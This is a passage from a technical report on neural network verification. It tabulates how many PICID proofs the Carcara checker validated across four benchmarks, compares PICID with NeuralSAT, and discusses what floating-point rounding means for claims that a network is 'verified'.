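| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | Proved | Proof valid | Proof has holes | Proof invalid | Check unfinished | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
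| SafeNLP | 128 | 1,080 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST | 512–1,024 | 540 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Carcara finished checking 532 proofs, of which 527 (99%) were valid. Those 527 cover only 88% of the 598 proved queries, because some checks ran out of time or memory and PICID writes no proof when preprocessing alone settles a query. PICID's proofs can also contain holes, which mark steps it could not confirm numerically. In one CERSYVE query, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, and the holes in the proof showed where the error could be.

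On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 135 queries in 76 seconds on average, while PICID proved 110 in 618 seconds on average. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs passed checking, and its checker relies on a floating-point MIP solver. PICID is slower partly because it does not use bound propagation, which Isac and colleagues consider hard to turn into detailed proofs.

A few projects prove the verifier itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does so for an incomplete method. Isac and colleagues report that Rocq-NN-Roll, presented in 2026, does so for networks with only a few neurons. Work on binarised networks is further ahead because of Yang, Tan and colleagues' proof-producing solver.

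### What "verified" guarantees in 2026

When a leading verifier reports a network as verified, it usually means that a program that has not itself been proved correct used floating-point arithmetic to find a negative dual bound for the real-number version of the network. These answers are often reliable in practice. The 2025 competition exposed no errors by α,β-CROWN, though it could not catch every false proof.

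A bound of −0.3 leaves far more room for error than one of −0.0000001. If rounding provably changes the deployed network's margin by at most δ, a rigorous bound below −δ also certifies that network. The value of δ has to come from an analysis of the actual hardware and order of operations, because a deployed network can differ arbitrarily from its real-number version, as Szász and colleagues show.

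A valid PICID proof gives a stronger guarantee because its user no longer has to trust the solver's tolerances or search, though the user must still trust Carcara and the preprocessing. An exact MIP certificate likewise depends on its checker, and also on the presolving and the big-M constants unless those have proofs too. Both kinds of proof apply to the network as computed in real arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in the deployed network.
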